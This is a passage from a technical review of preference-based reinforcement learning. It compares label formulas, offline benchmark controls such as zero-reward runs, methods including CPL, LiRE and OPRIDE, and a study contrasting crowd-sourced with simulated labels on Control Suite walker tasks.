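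The regret formula assumes that people judge an action by what an *optimal* agent would do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, replace the optimal agent with the one the labeller imagines. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. A labeller who expects expert driving prefers the cliff road, while one who expects a clumsy driver prefers the detour, even though the car in the cliff clip never left the road. The formula stays the same except that $A^*$ becomes the advantage under the policy the labeller has in mind.

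In their human study, Dandekar and colleagues found that beliefs about the agent's ability significantly affected preferences, and that simple priming could change those beliefs. Their synthetic experiments also showed that labellers often do better when they don't assume the agent is optimal. This is a problem for any fixed label formula in online training. A person who has just watched an agent struggle for an hour may prefer cautious clips, and may change their mind as the agent improves. A program that computes regret from an expert's values uses the same high estimate of the agent's ability throughout training.

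### How papers produce their labels

Most papers that train a reward model label by summed reward. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, do so for their Meta-World pairs, and *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reuses their labels. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the formula remains appealing because it makes learning a reward function simpler and a lot of research already builds on it. It also takes less computation than a regret label, which requires an estimate of $V^*$, so somebody has to train an agent that can solve the task before the labelling starts.

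Three papers on offline learning take that trouble, and in each the labels have a close connection to the theory behind the new method.

**CPL.** Hejna and colleagues built Contrastive Preference Learning on the regret formula. They use a version of reinforcement learning in which the agent also gets a bonus for keeping its actions random, as soft actor-critic does. There, an action's advantage is proportional to the log-probability that the optimal policy chooses it:

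$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a|s)$$

CPL substitutes the right-hand side into the preference formula and fits the policy directly to the labels, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. If the labels follow the regret formula and there are enough of them, the fitted policy is the optimal one.

To make such labels for six Meta-World tasks, they trained agents to about 50% success, recorded 2,500 episodes from each and cut out 64-step segments. They estimated regret using a separate soft actor-critic agent with 100% success. They trained this expert partly on the weaker agents' episodes, which should make its estimates more reliable for clumsy behaviour. They also had to change Meta-World to get good labels, for example by showing the agent the goal position, which earlier studies had varied but kept hidden.

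In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (**PPL**), Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object that CPL scores every clip as if the optimal policy had produced it. They define regret as $V^*(s) - Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, where $\pi$ is the *behaviour policy* that generated the clip. An action then scores badly if the agent that took it was likely to act poorly afterwards. The learner must therefore know or guess which policy produced each clip.

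The labels don't quite follow this definition. They come from the critic of an expert with 100% success, using a procedure based on CPL's. This critic estimates what the expert would achieve, not what the weaker agent would. Cho and colleagues also skipped the extra training on the weaker agents' episodes, and say their labels may be noisier than CPL's as a result. If so, the errors probably occur mostly on behaviour unfamiliar to the critic, unlike random flips.

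In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict advantages from the labels, then train the policy to imitate the recorded segments, giving more weight to those with a high total predicted advantage. To create the labels, they took the best agent from each soft actor-critic training run and compared the log-probabilities it gives to the actions in each clip. These log-probabilities stand in for advantages, by the equation above.

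Hejna and colleagues had also tried labelling by log-probability, which worked less well for them. One possible reason is that the label can depend more on how much the expert's actions vary than on how good the behaviour was. Suppose the expert draws an action from a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in one clip and 0.5 in another, and both clips always show its most likely action. The log-probability density is higher in the first clip by $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ per step, or about 103 over 64 steps. By comparison, moving an action one standard deviation away from the most likely one lowers the log-density by only 0.5. The expert isn't always very good either. On Lever Pull, the best agent in Taranovic and colleagues' data succeeded 80% of the time.

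### Whether the match favours the new method

A method can look good because its labels come from the same formula that it assumes. This is a real concern for CPL, because labels from a different formula could seriously harm it. In the example with the robot on a line, a summed-reward labeller prefers clip A. CPL's loss would then make moving away from the goal more likely at 1 to 3 metres, and moving towards it less likely at 6 to 8. Other labels might outweigh this one, but CPL has no separate reward model in which to record that clip A simply took place in a better area.

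The opposite mismatch is much less harmful. CPL's main competitor in these studies is P-IQL, which fits a reward model as if labels came from summed reward and then trains a policy on it with an offline algorithm. Given regret labels, the reward model learns advantages, which P-IQL then uses as rewards. Hejna and colleagues prove that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged if the learned function has no errors. It also makes the task easier. On the line, a robot that receives advantages as rewards gets 0 for each step towards the goal and a penalty for anything else, so it can choose well by looking one step ahead. Hejna and colleagues conclude that P-IQL should do better with regret labels than with labels based on summed reward.

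This is a good argument, but it shows only that regret labels are fair to P-IQL *in principle*, because a few thousand labels won't produce an error-free function. And if regret labels suit both methods while summed-reward labels suit only P-IQL, the choice of labels still determines whether CPL can compete.

In published results, methods that match the way the labels were generated don't consistently do better. In the original CPL experiments with one comparison per segment and coordinate observations, CPL beat P-IQL on five of six tasks. Two later studies also used labels meant to reflect advantage, but found that P-IQL beat CPL. The table gives average success rates over six tasks for the PPL study and ten for the PAWS study. "Mixed" data includes episodes from agents with 20% success as well as 50%, and "dense" means that every pair of segments has a label.

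| Study and data | P-IQL | CPL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, 50% agents, dense | 62.7% | 50.9% | 68.2% |
| Cho and colleagues, 50% agents, sparse | 68.7% | 51.1% | 71.7% |
| Cho and colleagues, mixed, dense | 52.3% | 34.1% | 57.5% |
| Cho and colleagues, mixed, sparse | 57.8% | 40.4% | 66.2% |
| Taranovic and colleagues, 50 labels | 48.9% | 42.9% | 50.8–51.6% |
| Taranovic and colleagues, 500 labels | 70.7% | 67.6% | 78.2–78.3% |

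P-IQL beat CPL in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset in the PPL study. The PAWS study is even stronger evidence against the objection. Its labels compare sums of an expert's log-probabilities, and CPL's loss compares sums of the learner's, so no other method in the study matches the labels more closely. CPL still did worse than P-IQL on average.

The recorded behaviour seems to matter at least as much as the label formula. PPL and CPL performed about equally on the original CPL datasets. With dense labels, PPL averaged 65% and the rerun of CPL averaged 64%. PPL did much better than CPL on Cho and colleagues' own datasets, which kept the steps after a success that the CPL code had cut off. Taranovic and colleagues drew their clips from four agents of different skill, so a clip tends to be good or bad throughout. That suits a method that gives every step in a clip the same weight,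 and they say that weights on single actions would probably do better if the quality varied randomly from step to step. A new method's gains may therefore come more from the choice of data than from the choice of labels.

These comparisons can't show how much CPL gained from the kind of label it assumes, because every method within each offline comparison gets the same type of label. An online experiment by Cho and colleagues appears to use two types. PPL learned from regret labels, while PEBBLE ran on the B-Pref code, whose labeller uses summed reward. PPL and PEBBLE did about equally well on five Meta-World tasks, but both the method and the labeller changed, so the result can't separate their effects.

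A method may do worse when people don't label the way its formula assumes, though the evidence from human labels is slight. Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on four offline locomotion datasets from outside the two suites, with human labels from earlier work. CPL scored 109 against P-IQL's 89 on one Hopper dataset, but 48 against 72 on one Walker dataset. They suspect that the Walker labels don't follow regret, because a single person made them using rules planned in advance. That would explain the result, but they offered the explanation after seeing it, and the datasets differ in other ways.

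### What would support regret labels on these suites

Evidence from Knox and colleagues makes it plausible that regret labels are closer to human judgement, which is the best argument for methods that rely on them. But regret labels on Meta-World are still computed from the hand-written task reward, through an expert trained to maximise it, so using regret can't correct a reward that differs from what a person wants. Cho and colleagues found that PPL got the highest return on Door Open with a fairly low success rate, which they attribute to an imprecise reward.

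Some of the data needed to check the claim already exists. Taranovic and colleagues collected 1,000 human comparisons on Button Press and Door Open from ten people who weren't authors. They report how well agents learned from these labels, but not how often summed reward or regret would have predicted them. The informative pairs are those on which the two formulas disagree, such as a stalled arm near the goal against a distant arm making progress. If people's choices matched regret on most of those pairs, that would be direct evidence for regret labels on Meta-World, at least for these two tasks.

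Measuring the effect on rankings requires a different experiment, in which researchers label the same segments with both formulas, train CPL, P-IQL and the newer methods on each set of labels, and keep everything else fixed. If the order of the methods stayed the same, the choice of formula would matter little for comparing them. If the order changed, a ranking from simulated labels would apply only to people who judge segments the way that formula does.

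## Tests on fixed datasets, and whether the labels matter there

Fixed datasets make it much easier to compare methods with everything else held constant, because every method starts from the same recorded behaviour. In online tests, each method trains its own agent, so two methods request labels for different clips and learn from different experience. But a good score on a fixed dataset may come from the recorded behaviour alone. On several popular datasets, agents did about as well as usual after researchers replaced every reward with zero.

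### From a recording to a policy

An offline experiment usually has four steps.

1. The experimenter takes a stored dataset of states, actions and next states, and hides the rewards.
2. The method collects labels on pairs of segments from the dataset and fits a reward model to those labels, as online methods do.
3. The reward model assigns a predicted reward to every stored step, including the many steps that no labeller saw.
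4. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the result. The policy acts in the simulator only to receive its score.

Step 4 needs a special algorithm. An ordinary one may overrate an action that never occurs in the data, and offline it can't try the action and find out. Offline algorithms are therefore *pessimistic*, which means that they avoid or mark down behaviour that the data doesn't cover. Most of the studies below use implicit Q-learning (IQL). It estimates values from recorded actions only, then trains the policy to imitate those actions, giving each one the weight

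$$\exp\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)$$

With $\beta = 3$, an action with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as one with an advantage of zero. If all the rewards are zero, so are all the advantages, and every action gets a weight of 1. IQL then just copies the data, which is known as behaviour cloning.

Training every method on the same recorded data removes differences in data collection, but not always differences in which pairs are labelled. Some offline methods accept a given set of labelled pairs, while others choose their own pairs from the recording. A comparison between these two kinds can't separate the effect of the choice of pairs from the effect of how each method uses the labels.

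### Replacing the rewards with zeros

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether the reward matters on D4RL, a widely used collection of offline datasets. They trained agents on 17 of its datasets with the true reward, with a reward of zero, and with a constant reward equal to the dataset's average. The figures below are returns, averaged over three seeds, for advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which weights recorded actions much as IQL does.

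| Dataset | True reward | Constant | Zero | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4,138 | 3,935 | 3,830 | −286 |
| Maze, medium size | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |
| Merging traffic | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 |

On both Hopper datasets, training with a constant reward worked slightly better than with the true one. On HalfCheetah, it did 3% to 5% worse. The reward mattered a great deal in the maze, where the recorded ball travels to random places and the reward is the only indication of which place is the goal.

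Shin and colleagues measured the loss as

$$\frac{\text{true} - \text{best of the other three}}{\text{true} - \text{worst of the other three}}$$

and kept the datasets where it reached 20%. Only 5 of the 17 passed, and on 6 the loss was zero. They conclude that datasets of expert behaviour need no reward. That is probably right, but their own expert rows are weak evidence for it, because AWR did badly there even with the true reward. It scored 468 on HalfCheetah's expert data, compared with 4,096 on the medium data.

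A dataset that fails this check can't rank preference methods either. Shin and colleagues compared five ways of choosing queries for their method, OPRL, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the true reward. On HalfCheetah's medium data, all five scored between 94 and 103. The zero-reward agent in the table works out at 95 on the same scale, so one of the five did worse than using no reward. In the medium maze, the zero-reward agent scored below 0, while the five ranged from 44 to 86. Choosing queries by disagreement between reward models scored highest there.

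### The survival instinct

Behaviour cloning explains some of these results, but wrong rewards can also produce agents that outperform the recorded behaviour. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents to find out why. They used five offline algorithms and three kinds of wrong reward: zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

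Their explanation has two parts. The first is that a pessimistic agent tries to stay where it has data for the rest of the episode, not just at the next step, which they call the survival instinct. The second is that the recorded data is biased, so behaviour that stays within it also happens to be good.

In Hopper, a fall ends the recording. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low value to steps beyond the data, and for illustration we can count each one as −1. If all the recorded rewards are zero, a hopper that falls after 100 of 1,000 steps has an estimated return of −900, and one that stays up has 0. If the true reward is instead reversed, so that good hopping earns −0.5 per step, staying up gives −500 and falling gives $-50 - 900 = -950$. The agent learns to stay up in both cases, although neither set of rewards favors doing so.

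Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises whatever reward it is given while staying within the data. If every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal at the task, changing the reward has little effect on performance.

In most of the Hopper data, the bias comes from recording length. Longer recordings have higher returns because a fall ends the recording. Expert data has a different bias, since a policy can stay within it only by acting like the expert. The HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so they have no length bias, and training on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavior cloning. Datasets that mix many stages of training also required a better reward, because a policy can stay within them in many ways, some of them bad.

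Control Suite episodes all last 1,000 steps, so falls cannot cause a length bias. Meta-World data can still have one. Li and colleagues recorded 110 attempts at each of 15 tasks, 10 by the task's scripted controller and 100 by the same controller with added noise. They marked successful attempts as finished and let failed ones time out at 500 steps. The algorithms treated a finished attempt as one that could continue forever, so success counted as survival. With wrong rewards, the two most pessimistic algorithms generally matched or beat behaviour cloning, and they clearly beat it on tasks such as Push and Reach. The data were also easy to imitate, and cloning often beat offline learning with the true reward.

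### Datasets where wrong rewards fail

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets on both suites to avoid this problem. For their main "medium-replay" data, they trained soft actor-critic on the task reward with three seeds and saved everything the agents did from the start of training. They aimed to stop at a success rate of about 50%, but they checked it only every 50,000 steps, and the final rates ranged from 32% to 78%. An agent that imitates this data copies mostly failures. A smaller "medium-expert" set, for three tasks, mixes scripted experts with random behaviour and with experts doing other tasks.

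They then ran the wrong-reward check on each dataset using IQL. On Walker-walk, the return was 840 with the true reward, 190 with every reward set to zero, and 234 with random rewards. For comparison, a walker that only stands still gets a return of 167.

The next table shows their check on the eight Meta-World medium-replay tasks beside their results with 500 queries. The entries are success rates in percent, averaged over six seeds. "Plain" is a reward model that scores each step on its own (called a Markovian reward model, or MR, in papers). Preference Transformer (PT) takes the whole segment as input, so a step's reward can depend on what came before. OPRL chooses pairs on which its reward models disagree. IPL and DPPO have no separate reward model. LiRE is the new method.

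| Task | True reward | Zero | Random | Plain | PT | OPRL | IPL | DPPO | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press Topdown | 88 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 12 | 35 | 4 | 67 |
| The same with a wall | 56 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 79 |
| Box Close | 93 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 52 |
| Dial Turn | 75 | 16 | 14 | 50 | 69 | 54 | 32 | 27 | 79 |
| Sweep | 98 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 43 | 94 | 27 | 10 | 78 |
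| Sweep Into | 79 | 25 | 23 | 25 | 21 | 26 | 32 | 23 | 49 |
| Drawer Open | 100 | 26 | 22 | 98 | 89 | 94 | 19 | 36 | 99 |
| Lever Pull | 98 | 1 | 1 | 51 | 82 | 55 | 31 | 10 | 96 |
| Average | 86 | 10 | 9 | 40 | 41 | 43 | 24 | 15 | 75 |

In these datasets, policies trained on the true reward score much higher than policies trained on wrong rewards on every task, so a method that scores well must have learned something from its labels.

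The zero column also shows where methods learned nothing useful. On Sweep Into, the plain reward model succeeded in 24.8% of episodes, compared with 24.7% for zeros. Without the zero column, a reader would probably take the 24.8% as a sign that the labels had helped a little. The plain reward model was also no better than zeros on either version of Button Press.

LiRE has the highest average by a wide margin and beats training on the true reward on two tasks. But OPRL did better than LiRE on Sweep, and DPPO reached 41% on the medium-expert version of Box Close, compared with 25% for LiRE.

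### LiRE's ranked list

Standard methods compare two new segments in each query. LiRE instead sorts segments into a ranked list and trains on every pair in the list.

Suppose the list has seven ranks, with the seventh the best, and LiRE draws a new clip. The labeller first compares it with a clip from the fourth rank. If the new clip is better, the next comparison is with a clip from the sixth rank. If it is worse than that one, the third comparison is with a clip from the fifth. A tie there puts the new clip in the fifth rank. After these three queries, LiRE can infer a label for the new clip against every other clip in the list. Because this is a binary search, the number of queries per clip grows only with the logarithm of the number of ranks.

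Choi and colleagues start a new list after every 100 queries. In their experiments, 100 queries ranked about 47 clips and produced about 1,130 labelled pairs. With independent pairs, 100 queries would have covered 200 clips and produced 100 labels. LiRE's labels therefore cover less varied behaviour but give much more information about how the clips compare. If A loses to B and B loses to C, the list also supplies the label that A loses to C, which encourages the reward model to separate the rewards of A and C more than those of neighbouring clips.

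A wrong answer early in a search can put a clip in the wrong half of the list and produce many wrong labels. Even so, when Choi and colleagues flipped up to 30% of answers at random, LiRE's performance fell less than a plain reward model's.

LiRE also replaces the exponentials in the Bradley-Terry model with the summed rewards themselves:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

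where $\hat r$ is always positive. Now the ratio of the sums matters instead of the difference. A two-to-one preference needs sums of 10 and 5, or of 40 and 20, so the gap has to be larger between good clips. Choi and colleagues suspect that this helps the agent tell the best behaviour from the merely decent.

They tested the two changes separately, and also tried training the reward model for longer. These are averages over the same eight tasks with 500 queries:

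| Reward model | 300 passes over the labels | 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs, exponential (plain) | 40% | 57% |
| Ranked list, exponential | 46% | 75% |
| Independent pairs, linear | 54% | not listed |
| Ranked list, linear (LiRE) | 75% | 81% |

In the longer runs, the ranked list raises the score by 18 points with nothing else changed. But the main comparison, which uses 300 passes, overstates LiRE's advantage. Its lead over the plain model falls from 34 points to 24 when both train for longer. Longer training raised the plain model's score by 16 points, while doubling its queries to 1,000 raised it by only 3, so its low score in the main table is weak evidence of how many labels it needs. Two of the eight results behind the 81% are identical to the second decimal, including their spreads, so one of them may be a copying error.

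### Three later studies

*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) reused the LiRE datasets and label rules to test APPO. APPO trains a policy against a value estimate that is fitted to score the policy lower than the recorded behaviour while staying close to the learned reward. This makes the policy cautious. Kang and Oh also prove a bound on how much data the theoretical version of APPO needs.

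With 500 labels, APPO's success rate averages 54% over the eight tasks, against 49% for the plain reward model. This 5-point lead is smaller than the 9-point difference between two results for the plain model, which averaged 49% when Kang and Oh reran it and 40% in the earlier paper by Choi and colleagues. Kang and Oh copied the figures for PT, IPL and DPPO from that paper, and their results table doesn't include LiRE, whose published average is 75%.

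Kang and Oh chose these datasets because training with wrong rewards fails on them. But Choi and colleagues had shown this only for IQL, and APPO is a different algorithm. Its adversarial training follows the same idea as ATAC, one of the two algorithms that did best with wrong rewards in the survival-instinct experiments. Wrong rewards can fail with one algorithm and work with another on the same dataset, so APPO should also be run with zero rewards. This test would be particularly useful on Sweep Into, where APPO reached 24% with 500 labels and 18% with 1,000.

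*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* also avoids D4RL because of the survival instinct. It uses ExORL, a set of Control Suite recordings from agents that explored for novelty without a task. The method first learns a representation of which states tend to follow which actions in the recordings. It then uses the labels to find the direction in that representation that best separates preferred segments from rejected ones, and fine-tunes everything together. With 2,000 labelled pairs, its average return on four Walker tasks was 763, compared with 254 for the best of five earlier methods. On four Quadruped tasks, the figures were 847 and 631.

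On Walker-walk, the five earlier methods scored between 199 and 220, which is suspiciously close given that they include LiRE, OPRL and DPPO, which differ in almost every respect. These scores are barely above the 167 for standing still. The second stage, offline learning from very poor data, probably failed for all of them regardless of what their reward models had learned. The recording contains enough to learn walking, since a representation method that received true rewards for 10,000 steps reached 824. The result is good evidence for the new method as a whole, but it can't be used to rank the earlier methods by how well they use labels. The new method also kept about 90% of its performance on Quadruped with 200 pairs instead of 2,000, which suggests that most of what it needs comes from the recording.

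*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cuts the budget to 10 queries per task. It trains several reward models and a value function for each, then selects for each query the two clips whose difference in value varies most between the value functions. For example, if one value function gives the clips 10 and 4 and another gives them 5 and 9, the differences are 6 and $-4$, which are 10 apart. This selection aims to identify the best policy and ignore reward differences that don't affect it. OPRIDE also discounts future rewards more heavily where the value functions' estimates diverge.

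Yang and colleagues' method averaged 65 on ten Meta-World tasks, against 30 for OPRL and 31 for PT. They also ran the wrong-reward check on seven tasks, four of which are also in the main comparison. All scores are normalised returns over five seeds.

| Task | Zero | Random | Reversed | OPRL | PT | OPRIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 58 | 34 | 5 | 11 | 17 | 59 |
| Push Wall | 82 | 80 | 18 | 7 | 75 | 102 |
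| Soccer | 33 | 41 | 44 | 34 | 51 | 45 |
| Sweep | 29 | 29 | 25 | 7 | 8 | 79 |

On Push, OPRIDE leads OPRL by 48 points but leads the all-zero reward by less than 2, so nearly all of its gain over OPRL comes from OPRL doing worse than no reward. On Sweep, OPRL and PT with ten labels both scored below the reversed reward. Evidently, an agent trained with a reward model fitted to ten comparisons can do worse than plain imitation. OPRIDE's gain on Sweep and Push Wall is real, since it clearly beats every wrong reward there. On Soccer, its lead over the reversed reward is within the spread between runs.

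### How a tie rule changes the labels

The four recent studies differ in more than their methods:

| Study | Fixed data | Steps per segment | Tie rule | Labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Meta-World and Control Suite replay data; Meta-World expert mixtures | 25 | Sums less than 12.5 apart (Meta-World) | 500 or 1,000 in the main tests |
| Kang and Oh | The Meta-World part of the same data | 25 | Tie unless sums differ by more than 12.5 | 500 or 1,000 |
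| *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* | ExORL, 16 Control Suite tasks | 25 in the test with 10,000 labelled steps | Small differences in return; no ties on Pointmass | 2,000 |
| Yang and colleagues | Own Meta-World data, and AntMaze | 50 | Labels described as binary | 10 |

The tie threshold of 12.5 comes from B-Pref's formula, which gives $25 \times 5 \times 0.1 = 12.5$ for a policy that earns 5 per step. In B-Pref the threshold rises as the agent improves, but offline it is fixed, so the share of ties depends on the recorded data.

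Imagine a varied dataset in which the summed rewards of 25-step clips are spread evenly between 0 and 250, the full Meta-World range. The chance that two random clips tie is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{12.5}{250}\right)^2 \approx 10\%$$

About 450 of 500 queries give a clear preference. In a poor dataset where the sums only reach 50, the same rule makes 44% of pairs ties and leaves about 280 clear preferences. On the Control Suite, where rewards over 25 steps sum to at most 25, it would make 75% of pairs ties if the sums were evenly spread. Two studies that both use 500 labels can therefore give their reward models quite different information.

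Ties also cause a problem specific to LiRE, which assumes that if A ties with B and B with C, then A ties with C. With a threshold, this can be false even when the labeller makes no errors. For example, suppose three clips have sums of 100, 110 and 120, and a difference of 10 counts as a tie but a difference of 20 doesn't. If the first two clips already share a rank and LiRE compares the third with the 110 clip, all three end up tied. If LiRE compares it with the 100 clip instead, the third ranks above both. Choi and colleagues found that LiRE did better with smaller thresholds, and that with a threshold of 25 on Button Press Topdown it did about as well as independent pairs with the same linear formula.

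### Controls to run on every dataset

Every offline preference study should report a zero-reward run and a random-reward run next to its main results, using its own offline algorithm and dataset.

The zero-reward run measures how well the agent does from the dataset with no information about the task. With IQL, this run is close to behaviour cloning, and with a more pessimistic algorithm, its score includes the effect of the survival instinct. A preference method's gain should be measured from this score, not from zero.

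The random-reward run is needed because a learned reward varies from step to step, and the offline algorithm reacts to that variation whether or not it is meaningful. Random rewards vary without carrying any information about the task. Unlike zeros, they also have a positive average, which can favour longer recordings. Neither control is reliably harder to beat. In Yang and colleagues' tests, zeros gave higher scores on Push, and random rewards gave higher scores on Soccer.

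A method should have to beat the better of the two. Li and colleagues suggest a single score for a dataset's bias: the best achievable return divided by the gap between it and the *worst* of the three wrong-reward results. That score is too lenient for preference learning. On Sweep Into, the reversed reward gave 0.1% success. If IQL's 79% with the true reward is taken as the best achievable, the score is almost exactly 1, which means no helpful bias. But training with zero rewards succeeded in a quarter of episodes, as often as training with a reward model learned from 500 labels.

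## Studies that put human labels beside simulated ones

Training an agent on zero rewards shows whether it needed labels at all, but comparing the effects of human and simulated labels requires an experiment with both. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed such experiment on either suite in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained the Control Suite's walker to stand, walk and run, once with labels from a large crowd and once with labels from an errorless simulated labeller.

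### One walker, two sources of labels

Metcalf and colleagues trained each agent for 500,000 steps using PEBBLE with REED's extra task of predicting the next state. Each agent received 1,000 labels in ten rounds, with the first round at step 10,000 and the last at step 190,000. In each round the algorithm picked 200 pairs of clips on which its reward models disagreed, and 50 people judged each pair after reading a short description of the task. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or answer "cannot tell". The most common answer became the label. The researchers discarded the pairs labelled "cannot tell", at most 27 in a round, and trained the reward model on a random 100 of the rest.

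The 2,033 paid crowd workers came from 46 countries and gave an average of 138 answers each, or about 280,000 in total. At 4 seconds per answer, that is more than 300 hours of labelling for one method on three tasks with the same body.

The ten runs, one per seed, must have shared their labelled clips. Ten rounds of 200 pairs on three tasks, with 50 votes per pair, come to 300,000 answers, which matches the total. Separate clips for each run would have required three million. The spread between runs therefore understates how much the result might change with new clips and new people.

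The scores are normalised returns, calculated by dividing the agent's return by that of soft actor-critic *at the same point in training* and averaging this ratio over a stretch of training. Early on, a score of 1 can mean that both agents are equally bad.

| Stretch of training | Stand, crowd | Stand, program | Walk, crowd | Walk, program | Run, crowd | Run, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
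| 20,000 steps after one shared round | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Agents trained on the crowd's labels did better than those trained on simulated labels after one round, about as well while the labelling continued, and worse after it ended. The biggest difference was on the standing task, where the agent trained on simulated labels rose to 0.96 and the crowd's agent hardly improved.

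### Why the crowd did better at first

No agent has any information about its task before the first round, so the same clips could be used for all three tasks and both sources of labels. This makes the first round the study's cleanest comparison, because only the labels differ. The crowd's label matched the program's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

The 58% match is further above chance than it looks, because the crowd sometimes called a pair equal and the program never did, so every tie counts as a mismatch. If 20% of the crowd's labels were ties (a made-up figure), random labels would match only 40% of the time, and a 58% match would mean that the two sources agreed on more than 70% of the pairs where the crowd took a side.

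Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the crowd did better because of these ties. At this stage the clips show a walker flailing, and two clips may differ only slightly in reward, so a tie is often the fairer label. The explanation fits B-Pref, where ties also helped on Quadruped-walk. But nobody tested it directly by running a simulated labeller with ties on the crowd's clips.

The study also concludes that labels don't need to agree closely for performance to be similar, since running had the lowest agreement and the smallest gap in scores. I wouldn't rely much on the running result.

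Soft actor-critic is slow to learn to run, so all the agents probably still ran badly 30,000 steps into training, and their scores would have been similar whatever the labels were.

A related experiment tested whether disputed labels do harm. Metcalf and colleagues trained agents on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement between people, and others on the 100 with the least:

| First-round pairs | Stand | Walk | Run |
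|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Random choice | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Keeping only the pairs people agreed on most made standing and walking worse. People probably agree most on easy comparisons, which may teach the reward model less. But only 173 pairs were usable, so the top 100 and bottom 100 by agreement had 27 in common. Only about 30 pairs reached even moderate agreement. Filtering by agreement might still help with a larger pool.

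### Why the program did better at the end

According to the paper, people can no longer guide a walker once it is competent because its clips look alike. Results from the walking task give this some support. The crowd's labels agreed less with the program's in the last two rounds, and in the final round the crowd declared ties about as often as preferences.

Standing has the largest gap, but it fits this explanation badly because people could evidently see a difference between the clips. By the eighth round they agreed strongly on most pairs, and their ties had become steadily rarer. Their labels also matched the program's slightly more often towards the end.

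Agreement rose overall too. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P$ is how often two people agree on a pair and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. It rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If there were only two answers, both equally common, two people would agree 55% of the time at 0.1 and about 73% of the time at 0.45. So the crowd became more united over the same period in which its labels lost their advantage.

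Perhaps the crowd agreed on something that the task reward doesn't measure. The final score is the task reward, so an agent that learns a different gait from people scores lower even if they like it. This could easily happen on the running task, whose target speed is 8 metres per second. An upright jog at 3 metres per second scores 0.48 per step, while a sprint at 5 metres per second, with the torso at 0.96 metres and leaning 37 degrees, scores 0.52. The program rates the sprint higher, but many people would choose the jog if asked which was the better example of running.

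The crowd's labels didn't guarantee the right gait either. Metcalf and colleagues note that the agent trained on them to walk runs instead, since both its feet leave the ground. The walking reward has no penalty for excess speed, so running doesn't lower the score.

Taste is a poor explanation for the score of 0.61 on the standing task. Soft actor-critic probably earns close to the maximum there, since it's the easiest of the three tasks. If so, an agent that scores 0.61 with a perfectly upright torso has a torso height of about 0.86 metres instead of 1.2, which is a deep squat. The agent could also score 0.61 by standing properly 55% of the time and lying on the floor for the rest. Few people would call either of these good standing, so the reward model probably failed to learn what the crowd wanted.

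The gap opens when the labelling stops, which suggests a further cause. From then on the reward model is fixed, and the agent has 310,000 steps to exploit the model's mistakes. A real user who saw the walker sinking into a squat could label a few more clips. The comparison is fair for a budget of ten rounds, but it doesn't show that people can't teach a walker to stand.

### Fifty votes and one user

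A majority of 50 votes removes most slips and much of the variation in personal taste, but most users of a preference method would be working alone. The kappa values give a rough idea of how often one person's label would differ from the majority's. If there are two possible answers and votes split in the same proportion on every pair, a kappa of 0.1 means that about 66% of people side with the majority, and 0.45 means about 84%. One person would then have disagreed with the majority on about a third of the pairs at the start and a sixth at the end.

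Some of the preferences that the study calls weak are fairly clear. It measures the strength of a vote on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (unanimous), and says that most first-round pairs fell below 0.4. If the scale counts only votes for one clip or the other, 0.4 is a vote of 40 to 10. (The paper prints the scaling constant upside down. With the printed value, even a unanimous vote would score only 0.17.)

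Crowd labels are cleaner than a single user's in one respect, but agents trained on them still did worse in the long run than agents trained on the program's labels. Crowd labels may also hide real differences between people, because a pair that splits the crowd 26 to 24 can get the same label as one on which everyone agrees.

### Human labels have helped on some tasks and hurt on others

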